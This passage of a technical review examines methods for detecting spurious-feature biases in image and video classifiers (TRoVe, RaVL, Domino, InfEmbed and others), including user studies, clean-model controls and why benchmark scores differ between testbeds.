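Varma and colleagues also used TRoVe's reports to improve the models with CoOp, a method that learns the text prompts for the labels while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For each reported cluster, they trained new prompts on the audit videos that had at least one frame in the cluster. When a test video had a frame in that cluster, the model used the new prompts instead of the standard ones.

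The table gives accuracy on test videos with any of the 20 highest-ranked features. An answer again counts as correct if the right label is among the top five. The affected videos are those from classes where, according to TRoVe, the features cause errors.

| Model | Affected videos | Accuracy on these | All videos with the features | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | 89 | 51.7% → 94.4% | 669 | 82.2% → 86.7% |
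| ViCLIP-B | 95 | 45.3% → 95.8% | 831 | 73.4% → 77.7% |
| ViCLIP-L | 98 | 71.4% → 96.9% | 866 | 77.1% → 80.7% |

ViCLIP-B had the largest relative improvement on affected videos, at 111%. The test using only the five highest-ranked features had much smaller samples, with 17 to 29 affected videos per model. In that test, VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy rose from 47.1% to 82.4%, or six more correct answers out of 17.

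The gains on affected classes came with some losses on others. The percentages and sample sizes imply that VideoCLIP-XL got 38 more affected videos right but 8 fewer of the other 580. When only the model's first choice counts, it got 39 more affected videos right and 25 fewer of the others. The two ViCLIP models did not lose accuracy on the other videos by this stricter measure.

A practical improvement is useful, but it does not confirm that TRoVe identified the cause of the errors. CoOp learns from correctly labelled examples, so it can improve accuracy without reducing reliance on static features. Suppose a cluster of playground scenes contains videos from only six of the 400 classes. Prompts that favour those six labels would usually put the right one in the top five, even if the model got no better at recognising movement. The model would be using the playground to narrow down the likely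 labels.

The results on Something-Something V2 make this explanation more plausible. Learned prompts raised VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy on affected classes from 7.3% to 97.6%, the largest gain in the study, even though Varma and colleagues attribute the model's poor performance on this dataset mainly to general weakness. The 14 reported biases could still be real exceptions. But learned prompts can raise accuracy this much where static bias is supposed to be rare, so they are a poor test of whether static bias caused the errors.

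The study has no control with random clusters. Useful controls would be prompts trained on random groups of the same size, on visually coherent clusters with low TRoVe scores, and on the whole audit set. The low-scoring clusters would be the most informative because they also contain similar scenes and probably only a few classes. If prompts trained on them helped just as much, the improvement would come from grouping similar videos rather than from finding biases.

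The accuracies before the new prompts are in some ways more informative than the gains, because they show that the weaknesses TRoVe found recurred in new videos. In test videos separate from those used in the audit, VideoCLIP-XL recognised only 51.7% of the affected videos, compared with about 87% of the others with the same features. Some of the affected classes may simply be hard, however. Comparing the affected videos with test videos of the same class that lack the feature would help to check this.

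## Whether people reach correct conclusions from a detector's output

Precision@K is useful only if someone who sees the same thing in nearly all the top frames will recognise the bias. That is plausible for the synthetic videos, where the shared feature is red. With an ordinary model, the person has to put into words what the images have in common, and that description is correct only if the model does badly on everything that fits it. A developer who gets it wrong might collect data to fix a problem that does not exist. The tool in *Clarify* (2024) uses people's short descriptions of a fault, such as "water background", directly to retrain the model, so a wrong description could affect the retrained model.

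### What students made of the groups

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this assumption with 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any faults. They then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and took each detector's top four groups for each object. As a baseline, they drew another 20 groups at random from images where the model had missed the object.

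Each student saw 12 of the 60 groups without knowing which method had produced them. The screen showed a group's top 20 images, with the model's errors outlined in red. The student described one kind of image that the model does badly on, then marked the images that fitted it. Three students described each group, giving 180 descriptions.

To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find photographs of the same object that were close to the description, and kept up to 40 that actually matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions, of which 70 (51%) were correct.

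The first row of the table gives the results by method. The other rows come from two alternative checks.

| How the researchers checked the descriptions | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the photographs closest to the plain phrase | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Against all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Against all photographs, with a different search | 48% | 67% | 89% |

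The methods rank in the same order in every row, but the percentages depend heavily on the check. CLIP tends to retrieve clear views, which are easy for the model. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs closest to the plain phrase, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs.

In the main check, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even that result may be less certain than it looks, because the test treated the descriptions as independent although each student wrote 12. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino at finding planted blindspots in COCO photographs, so a method that finds more blindspots does not necessarily give more help to people who read its output.

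Students found the detectors' groups easier to describe than the random ones. Their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images on average, compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that fitted closely were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the detectors' groups. This is a problem for Precision@K, which rewards lists whose images mostly share a feature. Newer detectors still aim for uniform groups, and Yu and colleagues require them so that the groups are easier to interpret.

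The students also often disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the detectors' groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Varma and colleagues had only one reader name each TRoVe cluster they checked, so they could not have noticed such disagreements.

### How a uniform group can mislead

A group can have an obvious theme and still mislead people about the model, as in the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues. Suppose an audit set has 1,000 photographs of zebras, and the model recognises the zebra in 800 of them (80%). People also appear in 200 of the photographs, and the model recognises the zebra in 180 of those (90%). A detector returns the 20 photographs with people that the model gets wrong.

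The model does better on zebras with people than on zebras in general. A reader who sees only these 20 photographs may conclude that it always fails on zebras with people, because the detector did not return the other 180, which contain the evidence against that conclusion.

Domino and PlaneSpot use the model's errors or confidence when forming groups, which tends to separate failures from similar successes. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this separation explains why fit and correctness were unrelated in their study.

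A detector that returns only failures can do well in tests with planted blindspots but could mislead people about a model that fails on 10% or 40% of a group. The SpotCheck models, for example, have near-zero accuracy inside each blindspot and about 99% outside, so there are hardly any successes inside a blindspot for the detector to leave out.

TRoVe offers some protection against wrong conclusions because its accuracy figures include the sequences that the model gets right. But a reader may still give a cluster too broad a name. If its frames all show a garden swing under low branches, "trees" also covers many scenes outside the cluster. The follow-up checks by Varma and colleagues guard against this, but only two of the six published results show a drop of more than 20 points, the threshold that Johnson and colleagues used.

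### Checking the complete group

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* that models often do not underperform on the complete group that a detector's output suggests. They cite Johnson and colleagues for this and did not measure it, so their paper is not independent evidence. The obvious remedy is to find everything that fits the group's description before drawing a conclusion.

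SemSlicer is a tool that uses a language model to decide whether each text in a dataset fits a description. It was tested on 26 groups whose members were already labelled. The models being evaluated did significantly worse than average on 7 of these groups. SemSlicer identified all 7, with one false alarm, even though its groups did not match the labelled ones exactly. Labelling 6,000 online comments for one group cost about $1.70. A similar check on videos would need a model that can reliably recognise the feature that defines the group in every clip.

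Some newer image tools include this kind of comparison. *GH-ESD* scores how strongly each object fits a description, including objects the model got right, and looks for errors that become more common as the fit improves. *VLSlice* (2023) displays similar and contrasting clusters, then plots how the suspected bias varies across the whole collection. In a study with 22 people, its users quickly assembled varied and coherent groups. However, the students' results show that coherent groups do not guarantee correct conclusions.

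Letting people choose the group can also bring the selection problem back. In *VISLIX* (2025), an expert examining a car detector searched for cars in snow and adjusted a slider until the group included 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. The reported precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27 imply that the group contained only about 3 correct detections. If the expert stopped the slider where the errors were concentrated, a wider search might have given much higher precision and recall.

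### What clean models add

A study can measure how often people see a bias that is not there only if it includes clean models, which do not rely on the planted feature, as well as biased ones.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models with and without a planted shortcut. The models judged the age of bones from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or named dog breeds. To create the shortcut, the researchers added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

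They then confirmed which models relied on a signal. They took images that a model had not assigned to the affected class, added the signal, and counted how many the model now put in that class. They called a model biased if more than 85% of the images switched, and clean if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. This tests reliance more directly than comparing accuracy on different images, because only the signal changes.

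Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that explain a model's predictions, rather than detectors that return groups of errors. Four of the methods produce heat maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction. The researchers gave biased and clean models the same images with the hospital tag, then compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated heat maps and 1 for identical ones.

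| Heat-map method | Bone age, biased | Bone age, clean | Dog breeds, biased | Dog breeds, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A reader who saw the tag highlighted in a heat map could not safely conclude that the model relied on it, because the methods also highlight the tag for clean models. Guided Backprop performs best when judged only on biased models, but it also highlights the tag more strongly than the other methods do on clean models. For dog breeds, the simple gradient method scored higher on clean models than on biased ones. The main false-alarm measure, which directly compares the heat maps of the biased and clean models, gave similarities of 0.45 to 0.73 for the tag.

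By contrast, the methods mostly failed to reveal blur, even in biased models. They also gave little sign of the bias when the inspected images lacked the planted signal, which might happen if a developer did not know what to look for.

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on the detector's false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models rely on a tag, and a detector flags 90 of them. If it also flags half of the 900 clean models, only 90 of its 540 alarms (17%) are correct. If it flags 5% of the clean models, 90 of its 135 alarms (67%) are correct. A test on biased models alone would give the detector a score of 90% in both cases.

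The clean models must be tested on the same audit images as the biased ones, with the feature present. Otherwise the detector might do well only because there was no feature to report. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes a clean dataset in its benchmark for training methods meant to prevent shortcuts. The benchmark combines pictures of clothing with unrelated backgrounds and varies the strength of the planted shortcut. The clean version keeps the clothes and backgrounds but has no shortcut linked to the labels.

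### How people rated biased and clean models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible misleading signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Clean, no warning | Biased, no warning | Clean, warning | Biased, warning |
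|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (importance of named concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the biased model, and only when they had been warned. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the methods, since even without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the biased model one point lower than the clean one. The warning lowered TCAV users' ratings of both models by a point, so general suspicion may explain part of their rejection of the biased model.

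The results for influential training images show most clearly why clean models are needed. Without a warning, people who saw these images gave the biased model a 3, compared with a 4 from people who saw only predictions. They also gave the clean model a 3, so the images seem to have made them more sceptical without helping them tell the models apart. Without the clean model's score, the lower rating of the biased model would have looked like useful caution.

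*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on biased and clean models, and argues that some kinds may reveal an unknown signal. That would be a reason to keep developing them, but a difference that a program can measure may be too subtle for a person to notice.

### Later studies with people

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people about biased models, but most did not test whether a person can discover an unknown bias. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generated written bias reports for two classifiers that judged people's age, one trained on data in which age was correlated with gender and the other on balanced data. Raters gave the reports average scores between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5. However, the researchers had already told the raters about the biases in the data, so the scores show that the reports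 seemed accurate and clear to people who knew what the biases were.

Participants in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) also knew that the models had learned shortcuts and had to mark the concepts that seemed irrelevant. In the *HiBug2* user study, participants said which of two tools they preferred, answering questions about coherence, insight and overall experience. People may reasonably prefer a tool that gives a convincing but wrong explanation if they never find out it is wrong.

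Two other works suggest this can do harm. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) divided 83 people into three groups and gave some of them extra material, such as accuracy statistics, with an explanation of a discriminatory model. As the title indicates, this material can lead people to support a model without good reason. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions, which suggests a wrong explanation can be worse than none.

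### From still images to video

The experiments by Johnson and Adebayo used only still images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to other kinds of data, such as time series. Some of the difficulties probably carry over to video. TRoVe gives its reader a set of still frames to name, which is much like the students' task, and frames from real videos are at least as varied as COCO photographs. The selection problem can occur with any type of data, because it arises whenever the reader sees too few of the model's successes.

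Descriptions are harder to check for videos than for images. Someone has to decide whether a clip counts as one of the "videos with trees" if a tree is visible for only half a second, and different rules could give different drops in accuracy. The rates of correct descriptions from COCO therefore can't be assumed to hold for a video detector.

Readers who see only still frames may also miss causes that involve motion. Suppose a model fails on clips with fast camera movement, most of which were filmed outdoors. A reader can see trees in the frames but not the camera movement, and will probably conclude that the trees cause the failures. Playing the full clips, including outdoor clips that the model classified correctly, would give the reader a chance to notice the real cause.

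The closest parallel outside still images is *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026). Its method finds sounds that recur in the moments that most influence a classifier, so that people can judge whether those sounds are shortcuts. In tests on data with and without planted correlations, the method revealed, for example, that a model was using laughter to predict applause. In a comparable test for video, researchers would show people a detector's output for biased and clean models, ask them to name any bias they found, and check their answers on new clips.

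## Why the same detector scores differently from one testbed to another

The table gives Domino's published results on all four main testbeds: its own, SpotCheck, the image models built for RaVL and the 101 video models built for TRoVe. The COCO row is for the repeat of SpotCheck on photographs.

| Testbed | Measure | Domino | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's own (photographs, X-rays, EEG) | Share of slices found | 36% | 36% (Domino) |
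| SpotCheck (drawn shapes) | Discovery rate, from 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.88 (PlaneSpot) |
| COCO photographs | Discovery rate, looser thresholds | 0.38 | 0.48 (PlaneSpot) |
| RaVL's image models | Precision@10 (random order: 21.2%) | 17.1% | 61.8% (RaVL) |
| TRoVe's video models | Precision@10 for each kind of feature (random order: 14.3–20.7%) | 48.6–63.1% | 97.8–100% (TRoVe) |

Domino looks like a fairly good detector from the SpotCheck result alone, but worse than guessing from the RaVL result alone.

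### Measures and units

The first two rows both give the share of planted faults found, but they use different rules for what counts as found. SpotCheck's rule is stricter in one respect, because a detector's groups must cover at least 80% of a blindspot. Domino still scored higher on SpotCheck than on its own testbed, probably because SpotCheck's faults are more extreme. A SpotCheck model gets almost everything in a blindspot wrong, whereas a model in Domino's testbed only had to be about 10 points less accurate on the slice.

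The last two rows are easier to compare because they use the same measure, their random baselines are similar, and Maya Varma led both studies. Averaged over all 101 video models, Domino's Precision@10 is 52%, which is 35 percentage points higher than on RaVL's testbed. Neither the measure nor the frequency of the planted feature can explain a gap that large.

The gap is more surprising given what Domino ranked on each testbed. On the videos, it ranked whole sequences, which limited its precision to roughly 65%, and it reached about four-fifths of that limit. On RaVL's testbed, it ranked image regions and had no such limit.

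Even within a single testbed, a detector's score depends on the measure. Domino's Precision@10 on the videos is three times that of random order, but its R-precision is barely better than chance.

### One list of errors under three scoring rules

Much of the gap may come from the testbeds' different definitions of a hit. In the earlier example, a model has learned to associate people with couches. It recognises 85% of couches with a person and 60% of those without, but 52% of beds with a person and 80% of those without. Suppose a very simple detector returns every photograph that the model gets wrong.

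The audit set has 2,000 photographs of couches and 2,000 of beds. In a balanced version, half of each show a person. In a correlated version, 95% of the couch photographs and 5% of the bed photographs do, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.9. The table shows the share of the detector's list that counts as a hit, with the share expected from random photographs in brackets.

| What counts as a hit | Balanced audit set | Correlated audit set |
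|---|---|---|
| Breaks the pattern: couch without a person, or bed with one (Domino's rule) | 72% (50%) | 12% (5%) |
| Shows a person (RaVL's rule) | 51% (50%) | 44% (50%) |
| Shows a person, counting beds only (TRoVe's rule) | 71% (50%) | 11% (5%) |

The model and the detector are the same in every cell, but on the balanced set the list scores well under Domino's rule and no better than chance under RaVL's. The scores differ because the bias causes two kinds of error. The model fails on beds when a person is present and on couches when a person is absent. Domino's testbed counts both kinds, but RaVL's counts only regions that show the planted feature.

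In the RaVL study, Varma and colleagues criticise older methods because a detector may return butterflies without flowers when the developer needs to be told about the flowers. That is a reasonable demand, but it means that a detector can score low on their testbed even if it found the errors.

Some scores are too low to be due to chance. At the strictest threshold, Distilling Failures had a Precision@10 of 1.5%, while random order had 12.5%, which is close to what a detector with no information about the planted feature would score. Distilling Failures seems to have systematically selected regions without the feature, perhaps because it had found the failures that occur when the feature is missing.

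TRoVe's scoring rule favors methods that look for errors, because it scores only the class whose accuracy drops when the feature is present. Its correlated audit set puts these methods at a disadvantage, as the right-hand column shows. So few of the bed examples include people that most errors on beds are unrelated to the bias.

### Vectors and the form of the answer

*HiBug2* offers another explanation for the weaknesses of Domino and similar methods: CLIP's vectors mix many attributes together, so clustering cannot easily separate the one that matters for a particular task. The SpotCheck results partly support this, because Domino did better there with the audited model's vectors.

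But the explanation doesn't work for RaVL's testbed, where Varma and colleagues gave every detector region vectors from the audited model and Domino still had the lowest score at the main threshold.

HiBug2 groups images by tags rather than by clustering. A multimodal model first lists attributes that might matter, such as background or lighting, and tags every image with a value for each. HiBug2 then searches for combinations of tags on which the model being tested has low accuracy. It drops combinations with fewer than 10 images and those on which the tested model does better than on the broader group they belong to.

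A detector that works from a list of attributes should do well on SpotCheck, where every blindspot is a combination of listed attributes. It would miss any fault outside its list, such as a hair-colour classifier's poor performance on vintage photographs. The way a testbed's makers define a fault can therefore favour one kind of detector.

### Winners on their own testbeds

In all four cases, the people who built the testbed also proposed the detector that did best on it. The SpotCheck comparison had four detectors, and the RaVL and TRoVe comparisons had five each. If all the detectors in each comparison were equally good, the chance that the testbed builders' detector would win all three of these comparisons would be 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/5, or one in 100, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

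A detector can score better on its own team's testbed for innocent reasons. A team usually builds a testbed because it thinks existing methods fail at some problem, and it designs its detector for the same problem. TRoVe, for example, aimed to find static features in video, and no earlier testbed existed for that. A new detector that lost to older ones would also be hard to publish, so published comparisons tend to favor the new detector.

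A less innocent possibility is that a team tunes its own detector using scores from its testbed but runs rival detectors only once. This can happen without dishonesty, because the team sees every design choice that raises its score as progress and has less incentive to improve the other methods.

The studies differ in how well they guard against this. SpotCheck tuned all four detectors in the same way, and RaVL used the official code for the rival methods. TRoVe offers less protection because it adapted the older detectors naively.

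The TRoVe comparison also leaves out RaVL, the method most similar to the winning one, although RaVL could have treated video frames the way it treats image regions.

On the other hand, Varma and Jean-Benoit Delbrouck, who worked on both RaVL and TRoVe, had also co-written Domino. They therefore knew how to run it, and they published two comparisons in which their own earlier detector did badly. The study by Johnson and colleagues is also reassuring, because all four authors had helped to create PlaneSpot, yet they reported that students drew more correct conclusions from Domino's groups.

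### Retests by other teams

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* tests a newer detector, InfEmbed, on Domino's testbed and on a version of SpotCheck. InfEmbed groups errors by their source in the training data. It starts from an estimate of how much the loss on a test example z would change if the model were retrained without a training example z′:

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Two test examples are similar if the same training examples influence them in the same way. InfEmbed compresses these influences into a vector of 100 numbers for each test example and groups the vectors with K-means.

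The method resembles Domino more than it first appears. If only the model's last layer is considered, the similarity of two test examples is roughly

[(y − p) · (y* − p*)] × (x · x*)

where y is the true label written as zeros and a one, p the predicted probabilities, x the activations that enter the last layer, and the starred symbols refer to the second example. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the right one a probability of only 0.1 on both examples. The first factor is then 1.62. If the model instead gives the right class 0.9 on the second example, the factor is 0.18. So InfEmbed groups examples that look alike to the model and on which it makes the same mistake. Domino does something similar, but needs the exponent γ to set how much the mistakes count.

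The table gives the mean Precision@10 on Domino's testbed, using trained models only.

| Data | Planted fault | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Rare slice | 40% | 65% |
| Photographs | Correlation | 45% | 55% |
| Photographs | Noisy labels | 60% | 67% |
| X-rays | Rare slice | 39% | 57% |
| X-rays | Correlation | 60% | 62% |
| X-rays | Noisy labels | 58% | 73% |
| EEG | Rare slice | 60% | 64% |
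| EEG | Correlation | 55% | 65% |
| EEG | Noisy labels | 90% | 81% |

InfEmbed leads in eight of nine rows, but by only 2 points on X-ray correlations. The paper reports that InfEmbed wins 1,219 of the 1,235 settings, which is hard to reconcile with that small lead. Precision@10 for a single slice changes in steps of 10 points, so winning nearly all of the 176 X-ray correlation settings should produce a larger average lead. Perhaps the count includes ties.

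On SpotCheck, the paper reports a discovery rate of 0.91 for InfEmbed and 0.85 for PlaneSpot. InfEmbed also had the highest false discovery rate in the comparison, at 0.15. But the discovery and false discovery rates for Domino, Spotlight and Barlow match those of Plumb and colleagues to two decimal places. They were probably copied rather than measured again, even though InfEmbed ran on a version of SpotCheck with fewer varying features.

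On photographs, Domino did worst on rare slices in the InfEmbed retest, but on correlation slices in the retest by Yu and colleagues. Both teams had a new detector to promote, so both had a stake in the results.

### What the audit set contains

TRoVe's audit sets contain the planted correlation, but RaVL's do not. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this difference in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* by running one detector on several audit sets.

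Their detector looks for biases in an image classifier without retraining it. It breaks the classifier's internal activations into a small number of parts, called concepts, which may correspond to a colour or a texture. For each misclassified image, it then moves the activations a in the direction that reduces the error:

a′ = a − d∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and d sets the size of the step. The detector records which concepts this step switches on or off. If a model relies on red to recognise the digit 1, correcting a missed 1 should tend to add red, while correcting a 4 that the model took for a 1 should tend to remove it. The bias score of a concept is the average of two rates:

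S = ½ × (net share of missed examples on which it switches on + net share of wrongly included examples on which it switches off)

If the step adds red to 14 of 20 missed 1s, removes it from 6 of 10 digits mistaken for a 1, and makes no changes in the opposite direction, S is ½ × (0.70 + 0.60) = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues report a concept as a bias if its score is above 0.55.

Researchers trained some networks on handwritten digits, with each digit in its own colour 95% of the time, and others on digits without this correlation. The audit sets had the same colour pattern as the biased training data, a different pattern, or none. The table shows how strongly the reported concepts were associated with the planted colours, compared with all other pairings of concepts and colours. The measure is equivalent to Cramér's V and covers only statistically significant associations.

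| Model | Colours in the audit set | Concepts reported per model | Association, reported concepts | Association, other pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Same pattern | 4.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Biased | No pattern | 5.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Biased | Different pattern | 2.7 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Unbiased | Same pattern | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Unbiased | No pattern | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The detector worked in all three conditions, but the reported concepts stood out least when the audit set had the same pattern as the training data. Vitry and colleagues explain that a shared pattern makes the informative errors rarer, as in the correlated set of couches and beds. If other detectors behave the same way, TRoVe's testbed is harder than RaVL's in this respect. The experiment used one detector and very simple images, so the size of the effect could be quite different on videos.

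The unbiased models provide the control that the TRoVe testbed lacks. At the threshold Vitry and colleagues used, their method reported one or two concepts per unbiased model, and these had almost no association with colour. Removing them lowered the models' worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and 75.5% with the other, although the results varied widely between runs. Vitry and colleagues conclude that their method does not detect biases where there are none, because no concept in these models scored above 0.7, but that cutoff is higher than the threshold they used.

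The choice of feature also affected the score. The digit 9 usually appeared in grey, and the detector reported no bias for it in any of the ten runs, whichever audit set it used. Vitry and colleagues suspect the network treats grey as a default and hardly encodes it. The same detector would have looked useless on a testbed with only grey features.

A third kind of audit set does not contain the feature. In one experiment, *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* uses bone-age models trained with a planted tag, stripes or blur, like those of Adebayo and colleagues, but audits them on images without such marks. InfEmbed returned a group of errors from the affected age group, but those images showed no tag. The evidence was in the training data, where about 80% of the images that contributed most to the errors came from the marked group.

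TRoVe could not have reported the tag from that audit set, because it can only return features that appear in the frames it receives. InfEmbed can trace the errors to their source, but it needs the training data, which developers of released models often do not share.

### Planted and natural biases

A red rectangle has nothing to do with whether a circle is moving south, but biases that arise naturally are often less clear-cut. When Varma and colleagues ran RaVL on released models, they found that one version of CLIP was 48.2 points more accurate on "fast food restaurant" when a shop sign was in view. Another version was 23.3 points more accurate on "restaurant patio" when there were chairs. A sign is good evidence of a restaurant, and chairs are almost part of the definition of a restaurant patio.

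Other findings were more obviously shortcuts. A medical version of CLIP was 15.3 points more accurate at recognising an enlarged heart when the X-ray showed metal clips from the patient's clothing. Researchers annotating natural biases would have to decide which of these cases count as shortcuts, a problem they avoid by planting rectangles.

Natural biases may also be spread over several features. In CelebA, researchers usually treat gender as the shortcut for recognising blond hair. The concepts that Vitry and colleagues found there were only weakly associated with gender, and seemed to represent features such as hair length, lips and eye make-up. Yet removing them raised accuracy on the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 45.4% on average, but the results varied too much for the comparison to be conclusive. If the model relies on these smaller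 cues, annotating only gender gives an incomplete record of the bias.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from real errors instead of planting a feature. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which of these errors a misleading feature might explain. It picked out 1,717 and proposed a feature for each, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

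Yang and colleagues then ran a counterfactual test on each remaining error, using an image generator to produce ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For example, if the model had labeled a sunny scene rainy because someone was carrying an umbrella, both sets would show sunny weather but only one would include umbrellas. They kept a case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. This left 124 cases, about 1% of the original errors.

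The test gives stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of existing photographs does, but ten pictures per set is a small sample. A model with a 50% chance of getting each picture right, with or without the feature, would still score at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the feature 13% of the time. With three such models, the chance that at least one would show this drop and pass the case is about 35% if their errors are independent. Human review makes a wholly spurious case less likely, but a few of the 124 cases may have passed by chance.

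The cases differ from those in the planted testbeds. In 37% of them, the largest category, the most prominent thing in the picture distracts the model. Another 33% involve things that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing, and this category is closest to what the RaVL and TRoVe testbeds imitate. Some of the rest are arguably not shortcuts, because a model that takes a mannequin for a person may simply have confused two things that look alike.

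Models other than GPT-4o also have these natural biases. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all older than the leading systems of late 2026. The models answered 23% to 51% of the questions correctly on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, where guessing would have given about 41%. They answered 64% to 85% correctly on ordinary questions from the same sources.

The collection contains only biases that GPT-4o could identify in its own mistakes and describe, so it probably leaves out the subtle ones that developers most need a detector to find. It also can't directly replace the existing testbeds, because each question has its own answer options, whereas TRoVe and Domino need many examples with a shared set of labels.

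The same procedure could work for video, starting from the errors of a released model on Kinetics400. The difficult part would be keeping the movement the same in the clips with and without the suspected feature, since any change in how a person moves could also change the model's answer.
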